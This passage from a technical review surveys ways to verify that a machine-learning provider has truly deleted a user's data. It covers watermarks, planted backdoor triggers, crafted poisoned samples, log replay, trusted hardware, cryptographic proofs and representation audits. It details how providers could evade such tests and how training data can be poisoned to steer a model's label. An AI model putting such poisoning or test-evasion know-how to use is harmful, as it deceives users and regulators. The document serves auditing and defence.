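Lu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an openly available language model, on 8,000 scientific abstracts. The abstracts came from 20 subject areas, with 400 from each, and each area stood for one data owner. They then retrained the model without one owner's abstracts and checked whether the scores separated those abstracts from the rest. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen text still in the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen removed text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

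The WaterDrum paper compares its measure with two common ones. ROUGE counts how much of the original wording reappears in the model's answer, and KnowMem checks the model's answers to questions about the text. To make the task harder, the paper sometimes adds copies or paraphrases of the departing owner's texts to the data that is kept.

| Similar texts in the remaining data | ROUGE | KnowMem | WaterDrum |
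|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 0.491 | 0.965 |
| Paraphrases | 0.960 | 0.450 | 0.963 |
| Exact copies | 0.334 | 0.492 | 0.957 |

When no other owner has a copy of the data, comparing the wording works as well as the watermark. The watermark is useful when several owners have the same material, as news agencies often do, because each owner's version carries a different pattern. But with exact copies, the departing owner's pattern disappears even though the model has just trained on the same abstracts from someone else. The score is therefore right for an owner who wants their own copy removed, but it could badly mislead a person who wants a private fact removed, because the model may still have learned that fact from another copy.

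The score also measures partial removal, which a pass-or-fail trigger test does not. Lu and colleagues retrained the model with different fractions of the departing owner's texts put back. The average score rose almost in proportion to the fraction, with an R² between 0.963 and 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight line through zero. These results depend on the watermark used. When they adapted SynthID, a watermark designed to identify a model's own output, the separation dropped to 0.549.

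They then applied four approximate unlearning methods, and none came close to retraining. Two of them, KL minimisation and task vectors, removed the departing owner's pattern but also much of the remaining owners' patterns. The other two, further training on the remaining data and a teacher-and-student method called SCRUB, preserved some of the remaining owners' patterns but left too much of the departing owner's. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that these two methods often failed to remove planted data.

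The evidence for the score's accuracy comes from retrained models, in which each text was either fully in the training data or fully out. An approximate unlearning method could stop a model from writing like an owner's abstracts but leave it able to report their findings, and the score would still be close to zero. Lu and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Owners also have to watermark their texts before the provider trains on them, so the method can't help with unmarked text that a model has already trained on. They must keep their keys secret, since a provider with the keys could look for the pattern. An owner could exaggerate the score to make the provider look bad, so Lu and colleagues require a trusted third party to confirm it.

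## Whether the test holds against a provider that wants to pass it

A provider may also try to pass the test without deleting the data. Sommer and colleagues allow for a dishonest provider that can behave in any way, but they analyse only two cases. In the first, the provider keeps the data and hopes that nobody checks. In the second, it also runs general backdoor defences on its model. The error rates they report hold for a provider that can't tell who is sending a query, doesn't know the trigger and answers everyone from the same model.

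### How realistic the assumptions are

To keep a provider from recognising testers and giving them a special model, Sommer and colleagues recommend that users send their queries through an anonymity system such as Tor, which relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin from the service. This suits services that don't require an account. But Tor can't hide a login or a credit card, and many commercial services ask for both.

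One suggestion for services with a login is that users cooperate, so that the person who requested the deletion doesn't have to send the queries. Thirty strange pictures arriving just after a deletion request could still attract attention. A tester can reduce this risk by spreading them over several days and mixing them with ordinary pictures.

It is harder to keep the trigger secret. The provider can't guess four random pixels, but it holds the marked pictures that contain them. These pictures are hard to find before the deletion request. In the CIFAR10 experiment, one user's 48 marked pictures made up one in 800 of the training pictures. The provider then learns from the request which 96 training pictures are that user's. Half of them have the same four pixel values and the same label, so a provider that looks for the trigger can find it.

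An honest provider may serve different models to different users, for example when it tests a new version on some of them or runs different versions in different countries. Testers can check for differences by sending the same triggered pictures from several unconnected accounts. If the account that requested the deletion gets the target label for 2 of 30 pictures and the others get it for 28, the provider is either running several versions or treating that account differently, and a regulator would have good reason to ask which. If the provider treats triggered pictures the same way whoever sends them, all the accounts will get similar results and the comparison won't reveal anything.

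Sommer and colleagues propose that the US Federal Trade Commission use undercover testers, whose main benefit would be anonymity. The agency would give them software for planting triggers and running the test. Because the provider couldn't distinguish them from ordinary users, it would have to treat every deletion request as a possible test.

Recruiting undercover testers works best if many other people are requesting deletion too. Sommer and colleagues note that few users opt out of data collection even when they can, so the testers may have few genuine requests to hide among. Recruiting testers also doesn't protect the trigger, since a tester's deletion request identifies the marked pictures just as any other user's would.

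### The request reveals what the user will check

The main criticism of existing tests in *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is that the provider can work out from the deletion request which answers the user will check and what those answers would be after an honest deletion. This is possible because the user judges the deletion by the model's answers to the same samples they asked the provider to delete.

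This description fits membership inference exactly. It fits the trigger test a little less well, because Sommer and colleagues put the trigger on pictures the provider has never seen. The criticism still applies, since those pictures carry the same trigger as the ones in the request. In experiments, Xu and colleagues found that a provider could pass both kinds of test without unlearning anything.

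Sommer and colleagues considered a provider with a perfect backdoor defence. They think such a defence is unlikely to exist, partly because earlier research found that models have to memorise some of their training data to learn well from a limited amount of it. This argument is reasonable if the provider has to find unknown backdoors among everyone's data, but it is much weaker if the provider has received a list of the samples in question, because suppressing one known pattern doesn't require giving up memorisation in general.

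### Checking a sample that the request does not mention

Xu and colleagues propose a test called IndirectVerify, in which the user requests the deletion of one set of samples and checks the model's answer to a different one. Suppose the user has a photograph of a dog that is not in the training data:

1. The user chooses the dog photograph as the "reaction sample" and keeps it secret. They also choose a wrong label for it, such as "frog".
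2. They make tiny changes to the pixels of many training pictures, so that training on these pictures pushes the model towards labelling the dog "frog". The altered pictures keep their correct labels.
3. They upload the altered pictures with the rest of their data, and the provider trains the model.
4. They submit the dog photograph. If the model mislabels it, the preparation has worked.
5. They ask the provider to delete the altered pictures and do not mention the dog.
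6. After the provider reports the deletion, they submit the dog photograph again. If the model now labels it "dog", they conclude that the provider removed the altered pictures. If the label is still wrong, they conclude that it did not.

The second step is the difficult one. The user wants the finished model to make as small an error as possible on the dog photograph when "frog" counts as the right answer. Testing each possible change to the pixels by training a whole model would take far too long, so Xu and colleagues compare directions of training instead. Let $x_t$ be the reaction sample and $y_{\text{target}}$ its wrong label. The user alters $m$ training pictures $x_i$ by small amounts $\Delta_i$ and keeps their labels $y_i$. With $\ell$ for the error of the model $M$ and $w$ for its weights, the two directions are

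$$\Phi=\nabla_w\,\ell\big(M(x_t),y_{\text{target}}\big),\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_w\,\ell\big(M(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i\big)$$

and the user chooses the changes that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle\Phi,\Psi\rangle}{\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert\Psi\rVert}$$

Φ is the gradient of the model's error on the dog picture when the label is "frog", meaning the direction of weight change that increases this error fastest. Ψ is the average gradient for the altered pictures with their correct labels. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to Ψ. If Φ and Ψ point the same way, every step that reduces the error on the altered pictures also brings the model closer to labelling the dog "frog".

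The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when the directions are the same, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Xu and colleagues use the angle because the lengths of these gradients vary greatly during training.

To explain why deletion should restore the correct label, they estimate how removing a set of samples $D_u$ from $n$ training samples changes the error on the reaction sample with its true label $y_t$:

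$$\Delta\ell\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_w\ell\big(M(x_t),y_t\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in D_u}\nabla_w\ell\big(M(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A negative result means the removal reduces the error on the dog. The paper's formula has a minus sign in front, but its derivation leads to a plus.

The estimate also assumes that the training error has a single lowest point, which is not true of deep networks. With a simple model trained on MNIST, Xu and colleagues used the formula to find the most harmful training digit for each of five misclassified test digits. Retraining without that digit corrected the mistake. On CIFAR10 with a ResNet, removing the samples the formula identified did not reduce the error. They therefore construct harmful samples instead of searching for existing ones, and the case for using the method on large networks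 depends on experiments.

### How well IndirectVerify works and what it costs

In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues tested VGG and ResNet image networks on five data sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR-100. They altered 5% of the training pictures and simulated an honest deletion by retraining from scratch. The models misclassified all the reaction samples before the deletion and classified them all correctly afterwards.

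Altering the pictures hardly affected accuracy. Altering 1% to 4% of them changed a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR10 by less than 0.01%. IndirectVerify also withstood the two kinds of evasion that had defeated the older tests, but it has several drawbacks.

Altering 5% of CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures means altering 2,500 of them, whereas the single EMNIST user in the trigger experiments needed only fifty to a hundred marked digits. If 500 users contribute equally, as in the CIFAR10 experiment of Sommer and colleagues, 5% is all the data held by 25 of them. Xue and colleagues also see the amount of data as an obstacle to using the method in practice.

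The user needs to know the provider's network architecture to calculate Φ and Ψ, but not the starting weights or training settings. Many companies don't publish their architecture. The calculation also takes computing power, which Xu and colleagues suggest a trusted third party could supply.

The verdict depends on the label of one picture, and Xu and colleagues leave a proper hypothesis test to future work. Suppose an honestly retrained model would still mislabel the reaction sample 5% of the time. A user with one reaction sample would then falsely accuse one honest provider in twenty. If the user tested three independent reaction samples and accused the provider only when the model mislabeled all of them, the rate would fall to 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if each reaction sample needs its own altered pictures, the user would have to prepare 7,500 altered pictures in total. A dishonest provider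 would also pass whenever later training corrected even one of the three labels.

*Secrecy.* Xu and colleagues argue that the provider can't work out the reaction sample from the altered pictures, because different reaction samples lead to different altered pictures and not every set of pictures has a matching reaction sample. Neither property keeps the reaction sample secret. The first property means that each set of altered pictures belongs to only one reaction sample, so in principle the pictures identify it. The user relies on the difficulty of finding that sample among all possible pictures, and the experiments did not measure how difficult this is for a provider that tries.

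Even with these weaknesses, the idea improves on the trigger test because the deletion request no longer contains the pattern that the user will look for. A regulator with its own data and computing power could use this approach, but most individuals could not.

### Why a finished model cannot prove that data is gone

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) argues that a model's weights can't show whether the provider has removed someone's data. This problem is more basic, and hiding the reaction sample can't solve it.

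Many definitions of unlearning count data as removed if the provider could have arrived at the same model by training without it. But each training step usually moves the weights by an average over a batch of samples, and different batches can have the same average. For example, 1 and 5 average 3, and so do 2 and 4, so someone who sees only the 3 can't tell whether the 5 was involved. Two data sets could therefore lead to the same weights even though only one of them contains Anna's photographs. A model trained on her photographs would then already meet the definition of having unlearned them, and the provider could claim to have done so without changing the model.

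Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a castle from toy bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, the builder can return the other friend's spare brick and leave the castle intact. The holiday photographs that Anna's cousin also uploaded are like those identical bricks. The argument also covers samples that aren't identical, as long as their averages nearly match.

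Larger batches make this more likely. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single sample and μ the expected update, the average $\bar g$ over a batch of b samples satisfies

$$P\big(\lVert\bar g-\mu\rVert\ge\varepsilon\big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Raising the batch size from 10 to 1,000 lowers this limit by a factor of a hundred. The averages are then so close together that it is hard to tell which samples went into them. In an experiment with a small network trained on MNIST, Thudi and colleagues found that they could use other digits to reproduce individual training steps to within about one part in a million. A provider may therefore be unable to prove that it left a digit out, even with a detailed training log.

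They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. To support a claim of unlearning, a provider has to use a procedure that removes the data's influence and give outsiders evidence that it carried the procedure out correctly. They compare this to differential privacy, which is also a guarantee about an algorithm and can't be determined from a single result.

Training data can affect a model's answers only through its weights, as long as the provider adds nothing to the answers. If two training histories lead to the same weights, the model answers every query the same way, and no test of its answers, including the trigger test, can tell the histories apart. A passed test therefore can't prove that the provider trained without the data, no matter which pictures the verifier sends or how many.

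The argument is much less useful to a provider that fails the test. The theorem of Thudi and colleagues applies to data sets drawn at random from the same source, and pictures with a secret four-pixel pattern and a deliberately wrong label don't come from the same source as everyone else's. Other data could conceivably teach a model the same rule, but the measured value of q shows how rarely this happens. With the CIFAR10 value of 7.75%, the probability that an honestly retrained model labels 28 or more of thirty triggered pictures as trucks is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹. An innocent explanation is still mathematically possible, but the test only has to show that it is very unlikely.

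Some researchers still hope to define unlearning by a model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that outsiders generally can't audit a definition based on comparison with a retrained model, and replaces the comparison with a condition on the outputs that an auditor can test statistically. A model that meets this condition and remains sufficiently useful also counts as approximately unlearned in the usual sense. But auditors would still depend on the provider to give them the outputs of the model it really uses.

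### Why failing says more than passing

Other researchers have also reported successful evasion. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a dishonest provider could pass the trigger test about as reliably as one that retrained honestly. However, the dishonest provider's models mostly scored close to honestly retrained ones on the forget set, so it is unclear how much of that data they had retained. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou and colleagues reported that three other checks on a model's answers accepted about 97% of submissions that involved no real unlearning, but their main experiments did not include a trigger test.

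Xue and colleagues attribute such results to a gap between how a model behaves and what it has retained. They regard tests based on planted data as only indicative evidence. That is fair for a passed test, which a dishonest provider has a reason to fake, but a failed test is stronger evidence because the provider has no reason to fake a failure.

The difference can be put in numbers. Let e be the share of data-keeping providers that evade the test successfully. The others leave their models unchanged and pass with probability β. A failed test then multiplies the odds that the provider kept the data by

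$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{deleted})}=\frac{(1-e)(1-\beta)}{\alpha}$$

and a passed test multiplies the odds that it deleted the data by

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{deleted})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{kept})}=\frac{1-\alpha}{e+(1-e)\beta}$$

For a strong trigger, β is practically zero. The table shows the results for false accusation rates of 0.1% and 1.1%. The higher rate would apply if one trigger in a hundred collided with another user's.

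| Share of data-keeping providers that evade the test (e) | Failed test, α = 0.1% | Failed test, α = 1.1% | Passed test, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 90 | 100 |
| 10% | 900 | 82 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 45 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 1.1 |

Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the provider kept or deleted the data, and that half of the providers that keep data know how to evade the test. If the provider fails, the odds that it kept the data are 500 to 1. If it passes, the odds that it deleted the data are only 2 to 1, which leaves a one-in-three chance that it kept the data. More queries don't help, because they lower β but not e. The calculation also counts a provider as honest only if it removed everything. A pass is even weaker evidence of deletion if the provider may have sincerely used an approximate method that erased little more than the trigger, because β doesn't cover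 that case.

Nobody has measured e for real companies. It may be low now, since a provider that ignores deletion requests to save money would have to spend some of the savings on evasion, and would first have to know that someone is testing. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of deletion when the only concern is carelessness than when the provider expects an audit. If regulators announced that they were using trigger tests, they would give careless providers a reason to delete data properly, but also give dishonest ones a reason to prepare for the tests.

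A failed test has innocent explanations too, such as a collision between triggers or queries sent to an old copy of the model. The user can rule these out by waiting until the provider says it has finished deleting the data, repeating the test and comparing several triggers. A provider that tries to delete the data but makes a mistake has still failed to comply, and the user is right to report it.

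A complainant can make an honest provider fail the test by uploading the same marked pictures through a second account and requesting deletion only for the first. A regulator can't rule this out from the complainant's results alone, but it can repeat the test with triggers it planted through its own accounts. If the provider fails that test too, the complaint no longer depends on the complainant's honesty.

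## Other evidence to set beside a trigger test

A passed trigger test does not show whether the unmarked data is gone or whether the provider prepared for the test, so someone ruling on a deletion claim will often want more evidence. This can come from the provider's training process, the model's internals or experiments on the unlearning method. All of it requires more cooperation from the provider than answering queries does.

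### Replaying the training records

A provider can log how it trained a model by keeping the starting weights, the settings, the order of the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. An auditor loads one saved copy, repeats the training steps that followed it and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If the provider retrained after a deletion request, the auditor should be able to reproduce the saved copies without any of the user's records, with or without a trigger, so the check also works for users who never planted one.

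Repeating everything takes as much computation as the retraining did, so an auditor would usually repeat a random selection. Suppose the log covers 1,000 segments of training and the provider secretly used the deleted data in ten of them. Repeating 50 segments would give the auditor about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and repeating 300 would raise the chance to 97%.

The records can be very large. In their 2026 study of verification, Zhou and colleagues measured how much data several unlearning methods store, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR10. SISA's 25 saved models took up 1.1 gigabytes. Amnesiac unlearning, which saves the weight updates from training so that the provider can subtract them later, needed 1.6 terabytes, about the size of 35,700 copies of the finished model.

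A provider can also fake a log. The same training step gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies. Thudi and colleagues found that other data can reproduce a training step almost exactly. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) note that attackers have fabricated training logs that pass this kind of check. They also object that the auditor sees the provider's models.

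Even a genuine log doesn't show which model answers the public's queries. The trigger test would expose a provider that retrained a model for the audit but kept serving the old one.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected region of memory, called an enclave, whose contents the rest of the machine can't secretly change. The processor signs a statement of which program ran in the enclave and what it produced, and an outsider can check the signature. A provider that trains inside an enclave can therefore give evidence of what it did without handing over its model.

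Weng and colleagues built such a system with Intel's SGX enclaves and SISA retraining:

1. The enclave makes a compact list of fingerprints of the training records and signs it. The user checks that their own record is on the list.
2. It trains the model in stages and signs a hash, a short code that identifies the finished model.
3. After a deletion request, it removes the record from the list, discards every saved stage that the record influenced and retrains those stages without it. It then signs the new list and the new model's hash.
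4. When someone queries the model, it signs the answer together with the hash of the model that produced it.

The fourth step lets the user detect a provider that retrains one model but answers queries with another. Checking every signature is impractical for users, so Weng and colleagues suggest a second enclave that monitors the answers.

They tested the system on 280,367 purchase records with a small two-layer network. For one of the five portions of the data, the lists added about 3 megabytes to the 135 that SISA already needed. Because the fingerprints are short, a lookup wrongly finds an absent record about 0.3% of the time, so a user whose record the provider has deleted could occasionally see it still listed.

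Scale was the main obstacle. The widely used version of SGX left about 94 megabytes of protected memory for applications, and a newer version left 188. Weng and colleagues left the use of graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, to later research. They also excluded side-channel attacks, in which someone extracts secrets by observing how the processor behaves, and assumed that the programs in the enclave had no bugs. The user also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

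If a provider accepts these conditions, an enclave avoids the trigger test's two main weaknesses, because its evidence covers unmarked data and the provider can't pass by recognising the test queries. But like the trigger test, an enclave can't rule out that the provider has a copy of the data or a private model elsewhere.

### Cryptographic proofs

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs no special hardware. Whenever the provider updates the model, it publishes a cryptographic proof that an agreed program produced the update. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the model or other people's data.

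The provider maintains two sets of records, the current training data $D$ and everything it has ever deleted, $U$. It publishes hashes of both, which it can't later match to different contents. If $R_i$ is the set of records to be deleted in update $i$, the provider has to prove that

$$D_i = D_{i-1}\setminus R_i,\qquad U_i = U_{i-1}\cup R_i,\qquad D_i\cap U_i=\varnothing$$

and that the agreed unlearning program turned the old model into the new one. The user receives a separate proof that their record is in $U_i$. Since the two sets can't overlap, the record is not in the training data. $U$ can only grow, so the provider can't put the same record back in a later update without failing the next proof. Somebody has to check every later proof for this to work, either the user or an auditor whom users trust.

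The provider must also prove how it trained the original model, because proof of the unlearning step is worth little if nobody knows where that model came from. The table shows the times Eisenhofer and colleagues measured for a linear regression on 100 records with ten values each, after which they deleted ten of the records.

| Unlearning method | Proving the training | Proving the deletion | Checking the deletion proof |
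|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 4 min 32 s | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Gradient ascent | 4 min 31 s | 53 s | 20 s |

Proving the training of a neural network with four hidden neurons took 24 minutes. A different version of the proof system cut checking to one second, but with that version, proving the training of the linear regression took about 34 minutes. Proving time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data. At that rate, proving a linear regression on CIFAR10's 50,000 images would take more than a year on the same server, so a company with a large network could not have used this 2022 prototype.

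The proof also shows only that the agreed program ran. Deletion proofs for amnesiac unlearning and gradient ascent are faster, but both methods are approximate, so even a perfect proof that a provider ran one of them doesn't show that the data's influence is gone. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave two problems out of scope. A provider could add the same photograph again under another user's name, and the proof doesn't show which model answers queries. They criticise backdoor tests for being only probabilistic, but those tests do examine the model that users query.

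### Measuring how strongly the model reacts to the data

An auditor with copies of the model from before and after the request can look for changes inside it. TruVRF, the method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, relies on the fact that a model has less to learn from samples it already knows. The auditor briefly trains a copy on some samples and adds up how far the weights move. With $w_i$ and $w'_i$ for a weight before and after this training and $\eta$ for the step size, the "model sensitivity" is

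$$MS=\sum_i \frac{|w_i-w'_i|}{\eta}$$

To check particular samples, the auditor measures the new model's sensitivity twice, once with the deleted samples and once with the same number of test samples it never trained on. If the provider removed the data, the two values should be similar. If the deleted samples move the weights much less, their influence probably remains in the model. This comparison is meant to catch a provider that deleted other pictures of the same class instead of the requested ones. In tests with retraining, it was right about 90% of the time on three image data sets. With SISA, accuracy fell to about 85%.

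A second measurement estimates how many samples the provider removed, which a trigger test can't do. The auditor trains several reference models on different amounts of data to learn how sensitivity depends on the amount. When the provider removed 1,000 pictures from CIFAR10, the estimate was 942. The estimate was between 2.3% and 9.7% too low in all twelve experiments that Zhou and colleagues list, so an auditor who took it literally would wrongly accuse honest providers of keeping some of the samples.

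TruVRF needs no planted data, so it can help people who gave their data away years ago. In a test with a face-recognition model, each comparison took about a minute and a half, and each reference model took another twelve minutes to train. Zhou and colleagues limited the method to classification, and the provider must hand over complete copies of both models.

Its results were worse when a different group, Zhou and colleagues (2026), tested it against providers that faked forgetting. It detected 16% of the fakes when the request covered a whole class and 80% when the request covered individual samples.

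### Comparing representations, with retained samples as controls

That study introduced Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), which examines the intermediate values that a network calculates between input and answer. The verifier runs the old and new models on the deleted samples and records how these values, the sample's representation, have changed. RUV measures the change in four ways:

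- which of the network's units respond most strongly to the sample;
- how far the representation as a whole has turned in a new direction;
- whether other samples have become its nearest neighbours;
- whether it now lies further from similar samples than is usual in that model.

Any update changes representations, including ordinary further training. The verifier therefore takes an equal number of samples that the provider was allowed to keep and measures them too. For requests about individual samples, these controls come from the same classes as the deleted ones, so if the user deleted ten dogs and five cats, the controls are ten other dogs and five other cats. For each measure $j$, the evidence is the difference between the average change in the deleted samples, $D_f$, and in the controls, $C$:

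$$G_j=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}S_j(x)-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}S_j(x)$$

If the provider only continued training, both groups should change by similar amounts and $G_j$ should be close to zero. The control triggers in a trigger test serve the same purpose. To see how large a difference chance can produce, the verifier randomly mixes the two groups 1,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. The provider passes only if at least two of the four measures exceed a threshold that a provider with no real deletion should reach at most 5% of the time. As in *EVE*, the verifier presumes that the provider has not complied until the evidence shows otherwise.

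Zhou and colleagues report a mean verification accuracy of 98.9% for requests to delete a whole class and 94.9% for requests to delete individual samples. In a separate experiment, leaving out the controls reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for samples. One audit took 4.4 seconds, while TruVRF took 91 seconds on the same computer.

This accuracy is for detecting whether the provider ran an unlearning method, not how well the method worked. After unlearning with SSD, an approximate method, CIFAR10 models still recognised 12.8% of the pictures in the class they were supposed to forget, compared with 1.5% after retraining. The SSD models passed 98.4% of the audits, and the study counts each pass as correct.

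Partial deletion is harder to detect. The table shows how often models passed when the provider retrained after removing only some of the CIFAR10 data it was asked to delete.

| Share of the request carried out | Passed, whole class | Passed, individual samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| All | 99.6% | 96.1% |

In audits of individual samples, a pass is about 240 times as likely after full deletion as after no deletion, but only 1.5 times as likely as after three-quarters deletion. A failed audit is also weaker evidence that data was kept than a failed trigger test, because 3.9% of the audits of honestly retrained models failed, compared with the 0.1% that Sommer and colleagues allowed for the trigger test.

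RUV needs both models, the deleted samples, samples that remain in the training data, and a runtime that exposes the intermediate values. It doesn't need the weights or the training log. Zhou and colleagues assume that the runtime faithfully runs the model the provider submitted, and they leave it to others to prove that the public gets answers from the same model. On CIFAR10, requests to delete individual samples covered 5,000 pictures in the main experiments and about 500, or 1% of the training data, in the smallest ones. A user with 96 training pictures, like those in the CIFAR10 trigger experiment, would request far fewer deletions.

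### Testing the unlearning method

An auditor who knows which unlearning method the provider ran still needs to know what that method achieves. Some methods come with the ε and δ guarantee of differential privacy, here used to limit how much the unlearned model can differ from one trained without the data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes a way to test such a guarantee.

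In the simplest version, the auditor prepares two batches of data and picks one at random. They train a model on that batch along with the rest of the data, then apply the unlearning method to remove the batch. The other batch is never used. A guessing program sees only the unlearned model and has to say which batch was in it. If the guarantee holds with δ = 0, the program can be right with a probability of at most

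$$P(\text{right})\le\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}$$

The exponent doubles because the program compares two unlearned models, each of which may differ from the retrained one by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

If a provider claims an ε of 0.5, the program should be right at most 73% of the time. If it is right in 90 of 100 independent runs, the claim is almost certainly false, because a method that met it would allow such a result only about three times in 100,000. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.8. If the program is right in only 55 runs, the result is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because a better program might have found a trace that this one missed.

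Sarmasarkar and colleagues used more batches, which allows the test to establish higher values. On CIFAR-100 they found the following lower limits when they chose the data to be forgotten at random:

| Unlearning method | Mathematical guarantee | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (limits the weights and adds noise) | Yes | about 0 |
| Hessian-based update | Only for simpler models | 142.5 |
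| Further training on the remaining data | None | 81.5 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | None | 79.5 |

An ε of 142.5 would allow probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁶², so it offers no protection. The Hessian-based method has a proof, but the proof assumes that the training error is convex, like a bowl with no separate dips. A neural network's training error isn't convex, so a provider could cite the proof in good faith and still be wrong.

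A low audit figure does not confirm that unlearning worked, as the result for model clipping shows. The audit found a limit of about zero even when the method was set to guarantee an ε of only 100,000, which is too loose to be useful. Either the method removed far more than it guaranteed or the audit was too weak to detect what was left. On two simpler problems with a guaranteed ε of 100, similar audits found limits of only about 1 and 11.

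Results also don't carry over between data sets. Gradient ascent left an obvious trace on CIFAR-100, but the lower limit was 0.17 on a text model trained on Shakespeare's plays. An auditor should therefore test the method on the same kind of data and model that the provider uses.

This takes many training runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 60 for each method that lacks a guarantee. For model clipping, they used 50 for each of twenty possible combinations of batches and another 100 for the test itself. The auditor also has to know the starting weights and the order of the data. A provider or a well-funded laboratory could do this, but the result would not show whether the provider ran the method on a particular person's request.

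Such an audit is most useful for interpreting a passed trigger test. If the provider says it used further training on the remaining data, and an audit has found that this method leaves large traces, the trigger's disappearance is poor evidence that the influence of the unmarked photographs is gone too.

### Which evidence to ask for

Xue and colleagues compare verification methods on seven points, including their theoretical guarantees, the resources they require and whether they need data planted in advance. In practice, the verifier lacks the access that most of the methods need, so the other points matter only for choosing among the rest.

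| Situation | Suitable evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | A trigger test with a control trigger in a second account, and the provider's written statement of how it unlearned the data; for text, a watermark such as WaterDrum's | Whether unmarked data has gone, and whether the provider recognised the test |
| Regulator with several accounts | Several planted triggers and controls, with queries from unconnected accounts; if the provider fails or the stakes are high, a demand for training records | Whether unmarked data has gone, unless the records show retraining |
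| Auditor with model access | RUV or TruVRF on both models, replayed samples of the training log, and a trigger test on the public service | Partial deletion, and whether the audited model is the one in use |
| Provider checking its own pipeline | An audit of the unlearning method, comparison with a fully retrained model, and trigger tests that use an "outlier" label | Traces that the audit was too weak to detect |

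To be more confident that the public service runs the submitted model, an auditor can send both the same ordinary inputs and compare the answers. If the provider has an enclave, its signatures are stronger evidence of which model is in use.

Whatever other evidence there is, a reader can judge a trigger test only if the report on it states:

- *p*, with the date of the measurement, the number of queries behind it and the number of marked samples;
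- *q*, and whether the tester measured it with the same trigger before uploading the data or with fresh triggers later;
- *n*, the number of queries after the request, with the number of target labels returned and the cut-off, which the tester should have fixed beforehand;
- *α*, the tolerated false accusation rate, and the miss rate that follows from cautious estimates of p and q;
- the number of triggers, with separate results for planted triggers and controls, and any triggers the tester discarded before the request;
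- the type of unlearning, exact or approximate, and whether this information rests on the provider's word or on records that someone has checked;
- the time between the request and the test, with the date on which the provider said it had finished and any model updates in between.
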